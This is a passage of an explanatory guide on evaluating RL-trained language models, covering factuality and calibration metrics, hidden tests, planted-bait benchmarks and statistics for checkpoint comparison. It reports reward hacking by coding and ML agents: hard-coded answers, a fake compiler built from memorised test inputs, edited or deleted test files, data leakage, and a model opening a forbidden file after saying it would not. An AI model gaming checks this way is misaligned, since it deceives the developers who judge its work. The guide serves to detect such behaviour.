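This is above 0 exactly when p is greater than t. The deduction is 1 point for t = 0.5 and 9 points for t = 0.9. For t = 0.75, the paper gives 2 points, but its formula gives 3. Developers can run the same questions at several values of t. A policy that can judge its own knowledge should decline more often as t rises. A policy that answers as many questions at 0.9 as at 0.5, and gets many of them wrong, is either overconfident or ignoring the instruction.

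A single score that combines the three counts can hide a change in guessing too. SimpleQA's is an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over attempted ones, which simplifies to

F = 2 × right answers / (all questions + attempted questions)

Answering one more question raises the F-score on average if the chance of being right is greater than half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 24%, close to those of o4-mini and GPT-5 Mini, therefore gains on average from any guess with more than a 12% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score encourages guessing and suggest a fixed deduction for wrong answers instead.

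The AA-Omniscience index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that declined every question would score 0. Jackson and colleagues point out that this score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they first tested.

Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, the share of questions a model failed to get right on which it gave a wrong answer, but this can be misleading too. In results from after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 has 67% accuracy and an index of 43, which implies 24% wrong answers and a hallucination rate of about 73%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gives nearly the same number of wrong answers, but its rate is 49%. Fable's rate is higher because it gets more questions right, which leaves fewer in the denominator. The lowest rate on the list is 1%, for a model with about 1 billion parameters that presumably declines to answer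 nearly every question it doesn't know.

### Checking long answers claim by claim

Wei and colleagues leave open whether accuracy on short questions carries over to long answers, which may contain dozens of claims. Evaluators test long answers by splitting them into separate claims, usually with a language model, and checking each claim against a reliable source. FActScore (2023) measures the factual precision of long texts in this way, LongFact (2024) provides open-ended prompts, and VeriScore (2024) considers only verifiable claims.

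Suppose the baseline checkpoint writes a biography with 20 claims, 16 of them supported, and the current checkpoint writes one with 50 claims, 35 of them supported. Precision has fallen from 80% to 70%. The reader gets 19 more supported claims but also 11 more unsupported ones. A reward model that can't check facts might credit all 30 extra claims.

A policy can score well on precision alone by writing three safe sentences and stopping. To guard against this, evaluators can decide how many facts a good answer needs, say 30, and also report the number of supported claims as a percentage of that target, capped at 100%. The baseline answer then scores 53% and the new one 100%. Trivial claims can still inflate both measures, so someone should read a sample and check that the claims matter to the question.

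### How to measure calibration

A calibration test needs a confidence for each answer, and there are three common ways to get one:

- Ask the policy to state a percentage along with its answer.
- Read the probability that the policy assigns to the answer's tokens. With multiple-choice questions, this is the probability of the chosen letter.
- Ask the same question many times and use the share of responses that agree.

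*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) used token probabilities to measure calibration. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option an average probability of 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability. Token probabilities work less well if the policy reasons before answering, because the reasoning has usually determined the answer before the policy writes it, so the probability is close to 1.

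Wei and colleagues measured confidence both by the percentage a model stated and by how often it gave the same answer across 100 responses to a question. The models they tested consistently stated more confidence than their accuracy justified, but for o1-preview, the frequency of an answer roughly matched its accuracy. Training can change the confidence a policy states without changing how much its answers vary, so it is worth measuring both.

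Let q be the confidence in an answer, between 0 and 1, and let a be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The two usual measures are

Brier score = average of (q − a)²

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − share right|

The groups contain answers with similar confidence, such as those from 80% to 90%. Lower is better for both measures. In this invented example, a policy answers 300 questions before and after training:

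| | Answers at 90% confidence | Share right | Answers at 60% confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 88% | 200 | 58% |
| After | 200 | 70% | 100 | 60% |

Before training, the policy gets 88 + 116 = 204 answers right, or 68%. Afterwards it gets 140 + 60 = 200 right, or 66.7%. A difference of four questions could easily be chance. The calibration error, however, goes from

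(100/300) × 0.02 + (200/300) × 0.02 = 0.02

to

(200/300) × 0.20 + (100/300) × 0 = 0.13

The 20-point gap among the 200 high-confidence answers is about six times its standard error, so it is almost certainly not due to chance. Average confidence has risen from 70% to 80%, while accuracy has hardly changed.

The Brier score rises from 0.198 to 0.247. Assigning 67% confidence to every answer after training would have scored 0.222, so the policy's varying confidence is now worse than a constant.

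Developers need both measures, because calibration error can be low even when the stated confidence is useless. A policy that is right on 67% of questions and always states 67% has a calibration error of 0, but its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports a real example, in which researchers used labelled examples to correct GPT-5-mini's stated confidence on one dataset. The calibration error dropped from 0.33 to 0.03, but the Brier score dropped only from 0.34 to 0.24. Stating 50% every time would give a Brier score of 0.25, so the corrected confidence was almost no help in judging whether a particular answer was right.

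Small tests also exaggerate calibration error. If 300 answers are spread evenly over ten groups, a perfectly calibrated policy will show an error of about 0.06 by chance. Developers should therefore compare checkpoints using the same questions and groups, rather than treat any particular value as good or bad.

### What training does to calibration

Models trained only to predict text tend to be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Kalai and colleagues explain that if their probabilities were systematically too high or too low, rescaling them would reduce the training loss, so training tends to remove the error. Reinforcement learning instead maximises a reward, which need not favour accurate probabilities. In the best-known case, GPT-4, OpenAI published charts in 2023 that show poorer calibration after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues describe one of these charts as showing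 that the pretrained model was well calibrated.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) helps identify which training stage causes miscalibration by comparing the base Mistral-7B model with a version fine-tuned on example answers and one that also went through direct preference optimisation. The version trained with direct preference optimisation was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The comparison covers only one family of models, but it suggests that preference training harms calibration more than fine-tuning in general does.

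Leng and colleagues' training experiments gave more mixed results. They trained Llama3-8B against a reward model and tested it on six datasets. When the policy answered without reasoning first, its calibration error fell on four of them, and accuracy rose on all four. They then added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts, so that the reward model's bias toward high confidence scores could influence the policy directly. Calibration error rose on five of the six datasets. On TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, it rose from 0.46 to 0.55. When they first retrained the reward model to score rejected answers higher if they stated low confidence, the error was 0.40.

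Calibration can get worse even when training uses no reward model. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, and tested them on HotpotQA and six other datasets. They rewarded one version only for correct answers and another, which they call RLCR, for calibration as well.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, calibration error |
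|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the training task, the reward for right answers lowered calibration error because accuracy rose. The resulting error of 0.37 equals the share of wrong answers, which is what happens when a policy claims nearly 100% confidence every time. On the other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and the error grew, so developers who tested calibration only on the training task would have missed the increase.

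The RLCR reward for an answer is

a − (q − a)²

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the policy maximizes its expected reward by stating q = p. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², so the policy still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A reward for calibration alone would drop the first term, leaving −p(1 − p), which is as high at p = 0 as at p = 1. A policy could then get the maximum reward by choosing an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods are open to this exploit.

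*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that a model's stated confidence usually falls in a narrow range before training, so reinforcement learning rarely tries other values. Fine-tuning the model on a wider range before reinforcement learning improved calibration across 16 benchmarks. Developers who reward stated confidence should measure calibration on unfamiliar questions and check how often repeated answers agree, because training now optimises the stated percentages.

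Overconfidence is still common in 2026. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) traces part of it to how models assess their own answers. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), models are significantly less confident in the same answer when the user supplies it. The question format therefore has to be identical for every checkpoint.

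*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on guessing an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence either was unrelated to accuracy or tended to be higher on wrong answers. The study covers one narrow task, and because it compares finished models, it can't show which stage of training caused the problem.

### Telling reward hacking from forgetting and refusal

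A fall in factuality or calibration shows that the policy has changed, but reward hacking is only one possible cause. Training on a narrow task can also make a policy forget facts or change how readily it declines to answer. Many false claims predate the reward training, so the policy must be compared with the baseline checkpoint. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in a model's pretraining data appear only once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

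Damani and colleagues may have seen forgetting in one of their runs. They fine-tuned a model on 500 worked examples before training it on mathematics with the RLCR reward. Its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 47.8% for the base model, while its calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.18. They suspect that the fine-tuning caused the loss of accuracy. A factuality test would have detected this loss even though the policy had become less overconfident.

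Models also vary widely in how often they decline to answer. *Know2Guess* (2026) separates questions that a model should answer from questions that it should decline. Qwen3-8B declined all the questions it should have declined, but also 36% of those it should have answered, so its accuracy understates how many questions it can answer correctly. Llama-3-8B declined only 11% of the questions it should have declined.

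The simplest way to distinguish these causes is to run every question twice. The first time, the policy may decline. The second time, the prompt tells it to give its best guess whatever its confidence. Invented results for 100 questions might look like this:

| Checkpoint | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when it must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40 | 20 | 40 | 48 |
| Guesses more | 47 | 46 | 7 | 48 |
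| Declines more | 30 | 10 | 60 | 48 |
| Has forgotten facts | 32 | 28 | 40 | 38 |

The last column shows that the first three policies have equal knowledge, although their ordinary accuracy ranges from 30% to 47%. Only the fourth has lost knowledge. Before concluding that a policy has lost knowledge, developers should reword the questions and sample several answers to each, because a policy that has only picked up a new answer format can fail in the same way. If the policy still refuses to answer when told to guess, multiple-choice versions of the questions may help.

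If a policy forgets facts but states the same confidence as before, its calibration error rises by about as much as its accuracy falls. To check whether the policy has also become more confident, developers can compare the two checkpoints' average confidence on questions both got wrong. Forgetting can't explain a rise there, since neither checkpoint knew the answers. Developers should also calculate calibration from the answers in the second run. Otherwise, a policy that starts declining hard questions removes them from the calculation, and its calibration appears to change even if its confidence in each answer stays the same.

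To check whether the reward caused the change, developers can take questions that the baseline declined and the current checkpoint answered wrongly, and score both responses with the training scorer. If the wrong answer consistently scores higher than "I don't know", the scorer is rewarding false claims. If it doesn't, and the policy also fails when it must answer, forgetting is more likely. A team with enough compute for a second run could repeat the training with a corrected scorer, as Leng and colleagues did, and see whether the loss disappears.

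## Hidden tests for code and agent tasks

Developers can check code by running it, so programming tasks allow a simpler held-out check than essays or biographies. The policy sees some of a task's tests and can run them as often as it likes, while the rest stay hidden. When it has finished, the developers run both sets and subtract:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

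Suppose a task has 20 visible and 20 hidden tests. A working program should pass about the same share of each. A program that just stores the visible tests' answers will pass all the visible tests and almost none of the hidden ones, so the gap between its two pass rates will be close to 100 percentage points.

### Hidden tests that combine features

Hidden tests can resemble the visible tests, or they can use the program in ways that the visible tests don't. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses the second kind for 30 programming tasks. The tasks range in size from a JSON parser, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

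The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in a single query. The hidden tests add no requirements, since the specification given to the agent already requires the program to handle such combinations, and the reference solution passes both sets.

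Visible scores were close to the maximum for almost every agent, but hidden scores varied widely. The gap between the two was about 43 to 48 points for Claude Code under all three search procedures used to choose which version of the program to refine next. Gaps grew with the size of the reference solution. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in lines of code. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, though, so it is a poor predictor of the gap in any one run.

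Some of the failing programs had features that worked separately but did not share data with each other. The most blatant exploit was a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a hash table (a structure for looking up stored entries) filled with memorised test inputs. Someone skimming a file that long could easily mistake it for a real compiler.

More searching did not reliably close the gap. Codex had its largest gap under a procedure that always keeps the version with the best visible score, as one would expect from selecting on a proxy. But OpenCode, another coding agent, had its largest gap under a different procedure, so the choice of procedure has no simple effect on the gap.

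### What a gap does not prove

An honest program can score higher on visible tests than on hidden ones, so Zhao and colleagues go too far when they treat any positive gap as a sign that the agent gamed the visible tests. Suppose each feature works 95% of the time, independently of the others. If each visible test checks one feature and each hidden test needs five, the program passes 95% of the visible tests but only 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the hidden ones, a gap of 18 points.

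Weaker models had larger gaps in SpecBench, which poor engineering would also produce. On these assumptions, a gap of 45 points would require more than a dozen features in each hidden test, so independent bugs probably can't explain all of Claude Code's results. But a single bug in shared code could make many hidden tests fail at once, so even a large gap may come from an unintentional bug.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by using a task with no unusual cases for a hidden test to miss. The policy must combine a few given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It receives one file with the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and another that checks the answer, and it can change both. The training reward is 1 if the check returns True. A separate calculation, hidden from the policy, tests the expression against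 the original numbers and target. If the policy earns the reward but fails this calculation, it must have changed the problem or the check.

For ordinary coding problems, Khalifa and colleagues showed the policy up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. A language model read each solution alongside both sets of tests and flagged only those that copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers that could not work in general. Failing a hidden test did not itself count as cheating, so a genuine attempt that mishandles an empty list, for example, should not be flagged.

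The study also found that exploits can enter training unnoticed through fine-tuning data. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned their models on solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping only those that passed the visible check. About 1.2% of the remaining 15,599 examples were hacks that had also passed the check. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had not learned to hack under reinforcement learning alone, but after fine-tuning on this data and then reinforcement learning, it hacked on more than 96% of problems. Llama3.1-8B hardly hacked after the same training, so the effect depends on the model. Developers who build training data from successful attempts should still check those attempts against the original task or hidden tests before training on them.

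### Hidden tests compared with other detectors

EvilGenie, the benchmark by Gabor and colleagues, compares hidden tests with three other ways to find hacks. It uses 154 hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The agent works in a folder with the problem, a file for its solution, the visible test cases and a script that runs them, all of which it can edit. The researchers hide a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agent.

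They also detect changes to the test files and ask language-model judges to classify each solution. People then review the suspicious cases. The main comparison covers Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table adds up their results on the 145 problems with sound tests, using counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Kind of solution | Passed all tests | Passed only the visible tests | Failed visible tests |
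|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 258 | 4 | 132 |
| Hard-coded answers or altered tests | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Heuristic | 3 | 3 | 25 |
| Deleted the test file | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Hidden tests flag the solutions in the middle column. Four of the nine were honest near misses that were too slow or mishandled an unusual input. Each of the four failed only one hidden test, so a single failure is weak evidence of reward hacking.

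Three heuristic solutions, all from Claude Code, also passed the hidden tests. A heuristic works on many inputs without solving the problem. For example, it might try every possibility when the input is small and always return 0 when it is large. Gabor and colleagues class heuristics as misaligned behaviour but not as blatant reward hacking, since an agent may offer one as its best effort.

Random hidden tests often miss such solutions because they resemble the visible tests. A heuristic that fails on 5% of the inputs the tests are drawn from has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of passing ten hidden tests. Developers can catch more of these solutions by writing hidden tests for inputs on which a shortcut would fail, such as very large ones. Gabor and colleagues suggest having an advanced model write a fuller set of tests.

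The hacking rate also depends on the denominator. Claude Code produced six solutions that passed only the visible tests, which is 4% of its 145 solutions but 9% of the 70 that passed the visible tests. The first figure is the share of all solutions affected, and the second is the chance that an apparent success is false. If training doubles the visible pass rate while 9% of passing solutions still fail hidden tests, the first figure doubles and the second stays the same. Developers comparing checkpoints should report both.

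Checking for changed files takes almost no effort, but it raised false alarms. In most of the flagged cases, Gemini CLI had deleted the test script after writing a correct solution, apparently because it had learned to delete files when it finished. In one case, Gemini changed the script before its last test run, which counts as reward hacking, but the solution it submitted was correct.

The best judges made almost no errors on the problems with sound tests. On solutions from Codex and Claude Code, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made none, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. But Gabor and colleagues report only 12 hacks across all the Codex and Claude Code solutions, and only four of those were on problems with sound tests. A judge that misses half of all such hacks would still catch all four about 6% of the time. People also read only the flagged solutions and a few others, so a hack that every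 detector missed would not count as an error.

The other hacks came from nine problems with faulty tests. Some of these tests rejected correct answers, as in SWE-bench Verified. An agent can hardly pass such tests without hard-coding the expected output, which Codex did on four of the nine problems. Each judge made three or four errors on these problems, though many of the disputed solutions could reasonably be judged either way.

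Despite these problems, Gabor and colleagues think hidden tests could be a useful first filter, because calling a language model for every solution can be expensive. None of the hard-coded solutions to clear problems passed all the tests. If the judge had skipped every solution that passed them all, it would have read 114 solutions from Codex and Claude Code instead of 290, and would have missed only the three heuristics. The filter should not also drop solutions that fail the visible tests, because two of the four hard-coded solutions failed them. In those two, Claude Code had stored the answers to only some of the tests.

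### Hidden data for machine-learning tasks

An agent that builds a prediction model can exploit the data instead of the test script. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in the data for three artificial tasks. The agent gets training data and a public test set it can score itself against repeatedly, while a third set stays hidden.

In the first task, the rows come from entities such as users or devices, and each row carries its entity's identifier. The number to predict is

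target = part that depends on the features + offset for the entity + noise

An agent can learn the first part honestly. It can also recover the offset by averaging an entity's past targets. This improves the public score because the same entities appear in the public set, but the hidden set contains new entities whose offsets are unknown. In the second task, the public rows have near-copies in the training data with exactly the same target. In the third, every label is a coin flip, so no honest method can expect more than 50% accuracy.

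Prasad and colleagues ran seven agents 180 times each. On average, two language-model judges labelled 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% for shared entities, 72.5% for near-copies and 16.3% for coin flips. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, at 20.8%. Kimi's figure is misleading because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Its rate was 46.8% among the runs that recorded experiments.

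Using an entity's history is arguably good practice if the same users will return. The instructions in half of the runs asked only for a better score and did not mention validity. The other half are better evidence because their instructions warned against shared entities and duplicates, and the judges still labelled 54.0% of those runs as hacking.

Developers need to look at the size of the gap between public and hidden scores. On the two tasks scored by prediction error, the hidden result was worse in all the runs labelled as hacking, but also in 72.4% of the others. The median gap was 1.005 in the hacking runs and 0.012 in the others. A small gap is weak evidence of hacking because choosing a model by its public score tends to make that score slightly too good, even without an exploit.

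Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that these gaps do not independently confirm the judges' labels, because the judges saw the hidden scores before deciding. A large gap may have led them to label a run a hack. Developers who want independent evidence can give the judge only the code and the record of the run, then compare its verdicts with the hidden scores.

### Planting an opportunity to cheat

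Hidden tests cannot detect that an agent copied a correct solution from somewhere it should not have looked, because the copied solution works and passes every test. The existing fixes that Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved in Cursor's audit are an example. Evaluators can measure this behaviour by planting an opportunity to cheat and recording whether the agent takes it.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) builds ways to cheat into text games such as Wordle. The model gets a simulated file system containing a hidden answer or source code with a bug. In two-player games, the file system contains the opponent's instructions or a file that changes what the opponent sees. A program flags any run in which the model opens the answer or uses the bug, so no judge has to interpret what happened.

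Across 12 models and four kinds of exploit, the hacking rate averaged 17.2%. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden answer but exploited the bugs in 28% of its runs, so a benchmark with only one kind of exploit would have produced a very different result for it. Most models hacked more often in harder games. Explicitly forbidding hacking reduced it but did not eliminate it. When models played a series of Wordle games and remembered earlier rounds, those that cheated once almost always cheated again, so evaluations limited to a single short task may underestimate hacking.

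The rule identifies exactly what the model did but not why, so it flags a model that opens every file to see what is there as well as one searching for the answer. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies the method to command-line tasks, using reference solutions or hidden tests as bait. It showed differences between recent models that EvilGenie did not, so a clean result on EvilGenie may no longer be strong evidence that a new model doesn't reward hack.

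*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for AI Safety, is designed not to count ordinary exploration as cheating. For each task, it defines what honest work requires, where the bait is, and which action counts as cheating. One task, set up as a competition, asks the agent to use visual clues to work out where a photograph was taken. The image's metadata points to a file containing the coordinates. Noticing the metadata is acceptable, but trying to read the file counts as cheating, even if the attempt fails.

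Most of the tasks rely on the situation to make such expectations clear instead of listing everything that is forbidden. In one run, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for an assessment of its own ability. After seven rejected designs, its reasoning summary included a statement that it should not look at a colleague's submission, but its next command opened the file. A judge that read only the stated intention would have passed this run.

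### Why published rates differ

CheatBench combines ten categories of task with equal weight, and scores nine current agents. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a reward-hacking test with 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives some of the results, and three of the models also appear in CheatBench:

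| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.2% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 50.9% |

Opus 5.5 has a far lower rate than the other two models in both tests, but which of those two has the higher rate depends on the test. Every rate is lower in Gray Swan's test, where the lowest reported is 0.8%, for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Astra's rate on CheatBench is 47%, but that is an earlier version, so the difference can't be attributed to the tests alone.

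One likely reason for the lower rates is the definition of cheating. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward-hacking benchmark by Gray Swan, probably the one in the tracker or a closely related one. An agent fails by breaking a stated rule, such as by leaking a secret or attacking systems outside the authorised scope of a security test. CheatBench mostly counts breaches of expectations that the task only implies. Phan and colleagues found that explicit reminders such as "Don't cheat!" can substantially reduce cheating, so a test with stated rules should produce lower rates. But reminders are not dependable, since Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when prompted to submit its own work.

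The choice of scenarios matters just as much. In Gray Swan's test of Beam, the model never left the authorised scope in five attempts at a security exercise that it could solve honestly. When leaving the scope was the only way to finish, it did so in four of five attempts. A benchmark with more impossible tasks would give the same model a higher reward hacking rate. CheatBench avoids obviously impossible tasks because an agent might reasonably think the task is broken and try to repair it.

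The same runs can give different average rates, depending on how the scenarios or categories are weighted. The Beam report lists eight scenarios, one with 44 attempts and seven with five each. Beam broke the rules in 17 of the 79 attempts, or 22%, but the average of the eight scenarios' rates is 29%. In CheatBench, more than half of Opus 5.5's overall score comes from mathematics, where it cheated 62% of the time by opening a supposed proof of the conjecture it was meant to prove. It never cheated in five of the other categories. Someone choosing a model for software work would learn more from its 0% rate in the software category than from its overall rate of 11.2%.

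The harness, the program that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands, can also change how often the model cheats. Averaged over nine categories, Muse Spark 1.3 cheated 41.6% of the time in its developer's harness and 96.6% in a general one. For GPT-6 Astra, the averages were 51.7% and 49.2%. Developers who use such a benchmark on a training run therefore need to test the baseline and current checkpoints with the same scenarios, prompts and harness.

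Rates from planted tests do not measure how often a model cheats in ordinary work, where there may be no exploit to find. *OWE-Bench* (2026) gave 14 models long engineering tasks without showing them how it would grade the results. Language models read all 2,912 attempts, and people checked each suspected exploit. Only 38 attempts (1.3%) contained an exploit, and the highest rate for any model was 5.3%. Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the final check used its own clean copies of the source and the checking code. Eight of the other exploits earned some reward, and the researchers set those scores to zero.

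## Deciding whether a gain is real

Suppose a training run has ended with a higher reward, a set of held-out scores and some notes from reading outputs. The developers must now decide whether to release the new checkpoint. A sensible order of work is:

1. Run the baseline and current checkpoints with identical prompts, settings and marking, and read the answers whose marks changed.
2. Calculate whether each change in a held-out score is larger than chance would produce.
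3. List the explanations that fit the scores, and run the tests that separate them.
4. Remove any suspected exploit and measure how much of the gain survives.
5. Have people with enough time and knowledge check a sample of answers, without knowing which checkpoint wrote them.

The cheap checks come first because a faulty marking script or a lucky draw can imitate almost any other explanation.

### What each pattern of scores could mean

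The table assumes that the reward has risen. Several explanations can be true at once.

| Held-out scores | Possible explanation | Test that separates it |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Real improvement | Remove the suspected exploit and have experts compare the answers |
| Up | Reward hacking, with a held-out scorer that shares the reward's bias | Score the same answers by a different method |
| Up | Noise | Repeat the comparison on fresh items |
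| Flat | Reward hacking | Remove the exploit and see whether the reward gain disappears |
| Flat | Lack of ability on the held-out tasks | Try easier items, and many attempts at the hard ones |
| Flat | Saturated or faulty test | Run a stronger model and audit the items that it fails |
| Flat | Noise that hides a real change | Calculate the smallest change the test can detect |
| Down | Reward hacking | Retrain without the exploit and see whether the scores recover |
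| Down | Forgetting | Reword the questions and require an answer to each |
| Down | Answer-parsing fault | Mark the newly failed answers by hand |
| Mixed | Reward hacking | Group the tests by scoring method, to see whether only those that share the reward's bias went up |
| Mixed | Forgetting, or improvement in only some skills | Group the tests by skill |
| Mixed | Noise | Correct for the number of tests, then rerun those that changed |

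Rising scores need to be checked with a second scoring method because scores can rise while answers get worse, as happened with IFBench in the constraint training. When scores stay flat, it is easy to confuse a lack of ability with reward hacking. For example, a policy may have improved at school algebra while the held-out test contains only olympiad problems. If it now solves easier problems that the baseline failed, the improvement is probably real but too small to raise its score on the harder test.

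Errors in a test also limit how much a model can raise its score by improving. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, re-annotated 5,700 questions from the MMLU knowledge benchmark and estimated that 6.5% of all its questions contain errors. Among the virology questions they analysed, 57% contained errors. A model that scores 93% on such a test can gain little more by answering correctly, and a further rise may mean that it has memorised wrong answers from the key.

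Parsing errors arise because a program usually extracts the answer from a longer text. *Position* (2025), a paper on testing the reasoning of base models, describes an output that starts with the wrong option, "C", and then explains why C is wrong. A program that reads only the first letter records C as the model's answer. If training changes how a policy lays out its answers, these errors can become more or less common even if its ability stays the same.

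### Whether the change is larger than chance

Suppose the baseline checkpoint gets 62% of 500 held-out items right and the current checkpoint gets 65%. Treating the two runs as independent gives a standard error for the difference of

√(0.62 × 0.38/500 + 0.65 × 0.35/500) = 3.0 percentage points

The rise is therefore about one standard error. Two equally good checkpoints would differ by at least this much about a third of the time.

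But both checkpoints answered the same items, so developers can compare them item by item. Suppose 40 items changed from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong. The other 435 items say nothing about which checkpoint is better. If neither were better, each of the 65 changed items would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test uses this to calculate

z = (improved − worsened) / √(improved + worsened) = 15/√65 = 1.9

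This is much stronger evidence from the same answers, but the test statistic is still just below 1.96, the usual threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.2 to 6.2 points, so the developers can't conclude either that the score improved or that it stayed flat.

A paired comparison of two checkpoints helps most when they rarely disagree. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares two kinds of change to a video system on tests of equal size. A 3.0-point gain from one was stronger evidence of a real improvement than a 3.5-point gain from the other, because fewer answers changed.

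Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of items a test needs. With one answer per item, it amounts to

n = (z + 0.84)² × variance of the difference per item / (true difference)²

Here z is the threshold, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of reaching it. In the example, 13% of items changed, so the variance is 0.13 − 0.03² = 0.129. For a true difference of 3 points:

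| Comparison | Threshold (standard errors) | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| One measure, different items for each checkpoint | 1.96 | 4,040 per checkpoint |
| One measure, same items | 1.96 | 1,130 |
| Ten measures, same items | 2.81 | 1,910 |
| Twenty measures, same items | 3.02 | 2,140 |

In the example, about 1,130 items would probably be enough to detect a true gain of 3 points, but detecting a gain of 1 point would take about 10,000. With 500 items, the smallest gain the test would detect 80% of the time is 4.5 points.

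The thresholds in the last two rows are higher because each extra measure is another chance for a false alarm. If nothing has changed and ten independent measures each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of measures. Holm's method is slightly less strict. With ten measures, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on until one fails.

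Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied Holm's correction for multiple comparisons to published MMLU scores for nine models, which make 36 pairs. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, even with 14,042 questions. Those gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, and each would have been significant at the 5% level if tested alone. Item-level results weren't public, so Chandrahas could not run a paired test, which might have separated more of the models.

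A strict threshold makes sense for claiming a gain, but it can hide damage. Developers should name one or two main measures before the run and apply the corrected threshold to those. A drop in any other measure is worth investigating even if it doesn't meet that threshold, because rerunning one test on fresh items is a small burden compared with releasing a worse model.

All these calculations treat the items as independent. But reading tests often include many questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may fail them all. On DROP, a reading benchmark, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one that assumes independence. Developers can correct for this by treating each passage as a unit, or by resampling whole passages to estimate the error.

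The policy's randomness also adds noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains that averaging several answers to each item reduces this noise but not the noise from the choice of items. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. He advises against lowering the sampling temperature to get steadier scores, because this changes the behaviour being measured.

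*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. If that applied here, the 1.9 standard errors would be about 1. The same paper compares two samples from one model as a null test, since any difference between them must be noise. Developers can run this test on the baseline checkpoint before trusting their error bars.

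Even a clear result shows only that these two checkpoints differ. Training again with a different random seed might not produce the same gain, so *PolyRoute* (2026) advises anyone claiming a gain of a few points to repeat the training with several seeds. Where this is too expensive, as it often is for a large model, developers should claim only that this checkpoint is better, not that the training method is.

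### Removing the suspected exploit

The strongest test is to take the exploit away and see how much of the gain survives. The quick version is to edit it out of outputs from both checkpoints and score them again:

surviving share = gain after removal / gain before removal

Suppose the average reward rose from 1.00 to 1.60, but rises only from 0.98 to 1.14 with the exploit removed from both sets. Then 0.16/0.60, or 27%, of the gain remains. Some or all of that 27% may come from another exploit that nobody has noticed. The length decomposition splits a gain in a similar way.

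To see what the policy would have learned if the exploit had never been rewarded, developers have to retrain it with a corrected or penalised reward, because rescoring can't show this. They should judge the new run by its held-out scores, since a penalty may lower the reward even when the answers are better.

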